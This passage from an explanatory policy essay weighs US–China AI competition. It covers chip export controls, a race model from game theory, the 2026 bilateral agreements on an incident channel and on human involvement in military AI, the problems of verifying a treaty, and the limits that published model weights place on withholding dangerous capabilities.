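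Chinese officials have been more willing to talk about shared dangers. According to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. But the Chinese press was hostile to Amodei's plan. Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which called it an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A government may sincerely want to prevent accidents and still reject a slowdown proposed by someone who also wants to keep its country in second place.

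The Center for American Progress, a think tank, thought it worth testing whether China would go further. It urged both sides to use their talks to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty.

### Do chip controls help or feed the race?

Supporters see restricting chip sales as the best way to lengthen the lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In January 2026, as Trump was easing the ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Amodei compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors,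 though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

The column in The New Indian Express argues that Amodei relies too much on chips. It uses a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the damage from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on these conditions, both players pause, both race, or both want to pause but fear that the other won't. In the fourth case, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the column, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips.

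On that view, telling Chinese leaders about accidents in American laboratories might do more to slow China down than an export ban. The effect depends on whether those leaders believe the reports, and a rival that wants them to slow down has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also doubts that a small lead in models would bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the country that built it would still control it.

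The chip trade gives some evidence for both sides. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. If he is right, controls can slow Chinese developers for some time. But they also give China a stronger reason to build an industry they can't reach. Controls therefore suit a slowdown of a year or two better than a long one, and they complicate the negotiations that a long one would require.

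### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

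Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested an AI agent breaking into websites in either country as a likely trigger. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

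Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The main result he announced after the Shenzhen summit was narrower, an agreement between the leaders that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He said this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety management, but Bessent's account doesn't confirm it. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

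| Measure between the two states | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September; leaders met again in November |
| Channel for serious incidents | Agreed; staffing and thresholds not public |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Agreed, according to Bessent, who described no way to check it |
| Limits on chip sales to China | In force, but imposed by the United States alone |
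| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by the United States |
| Inspections of chips or data centres | Proposed |
| Joint limits on self-improvement, or a pause | Proposed |

None of the agreed measures limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either verify the other's pace. The incident channel could still affect the race indirectly by giving both governments the same evidence about the danger. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

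The New Indian Express column compares a possible AI treaty with the nuclear test ban of 1963. That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed them underground. Later agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. A speed limit on self-improvement is harder to verify, because a data centre that is training a new model looks much the same from outside as one that is serving customers. The chip inspections described earlier could distinguish the two, but each country would have to admit the other's inspectors, or neutral ones, to its most valuable laboratories. A first agreement would therefore probably have to cover very large training runs but not improvements to algorithms.

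### Models that nobody can recall

Even a treaty between governments would come too late for some models. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their leading models, including DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and American companies have published some of theirs. Users can copy the files, change them and remove the safeguards. A developer that later signs an agreement can stop publishing new models, but it can't get the old copies back.

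This limits what a few careful developers can achieve by withholding a dangerous ability. Suppose published models trail the best ones by nine months, and hospitals and banks need a year to repair the security flaws that a new model can exploit. If the leading companies keep that model to themselves, the hospitals and banks get nine of the twelve months they need. Extending the delay would require an agreement with whoever publishes next.

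Published weights could also give OpenAI permanent grounds for using its adjustment clause, whereas a rival can withdraw an ordinary product or add the missing safeguards. Newcomers can build on a published model instead of starting from scratch, so a new competitor is more likely to upset a pledge between the existing ones.

A speed limit at the frontier is weakened less, because a nine-month-old model doesn't help the leaders go faster and is less likely than their newest systems to start recursive self-improvement. One person with a few machines may be able to use a published model to help with a cyberattack, but running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. Companies that rent out computing power could watch for use on that scale, if governments required it in every country with such data centres.

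Preventing the remaining misuse requires testing models before they are published. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be a start, but only a binding requirement in both countries would stop a developer from publishing a model that failed the tests.
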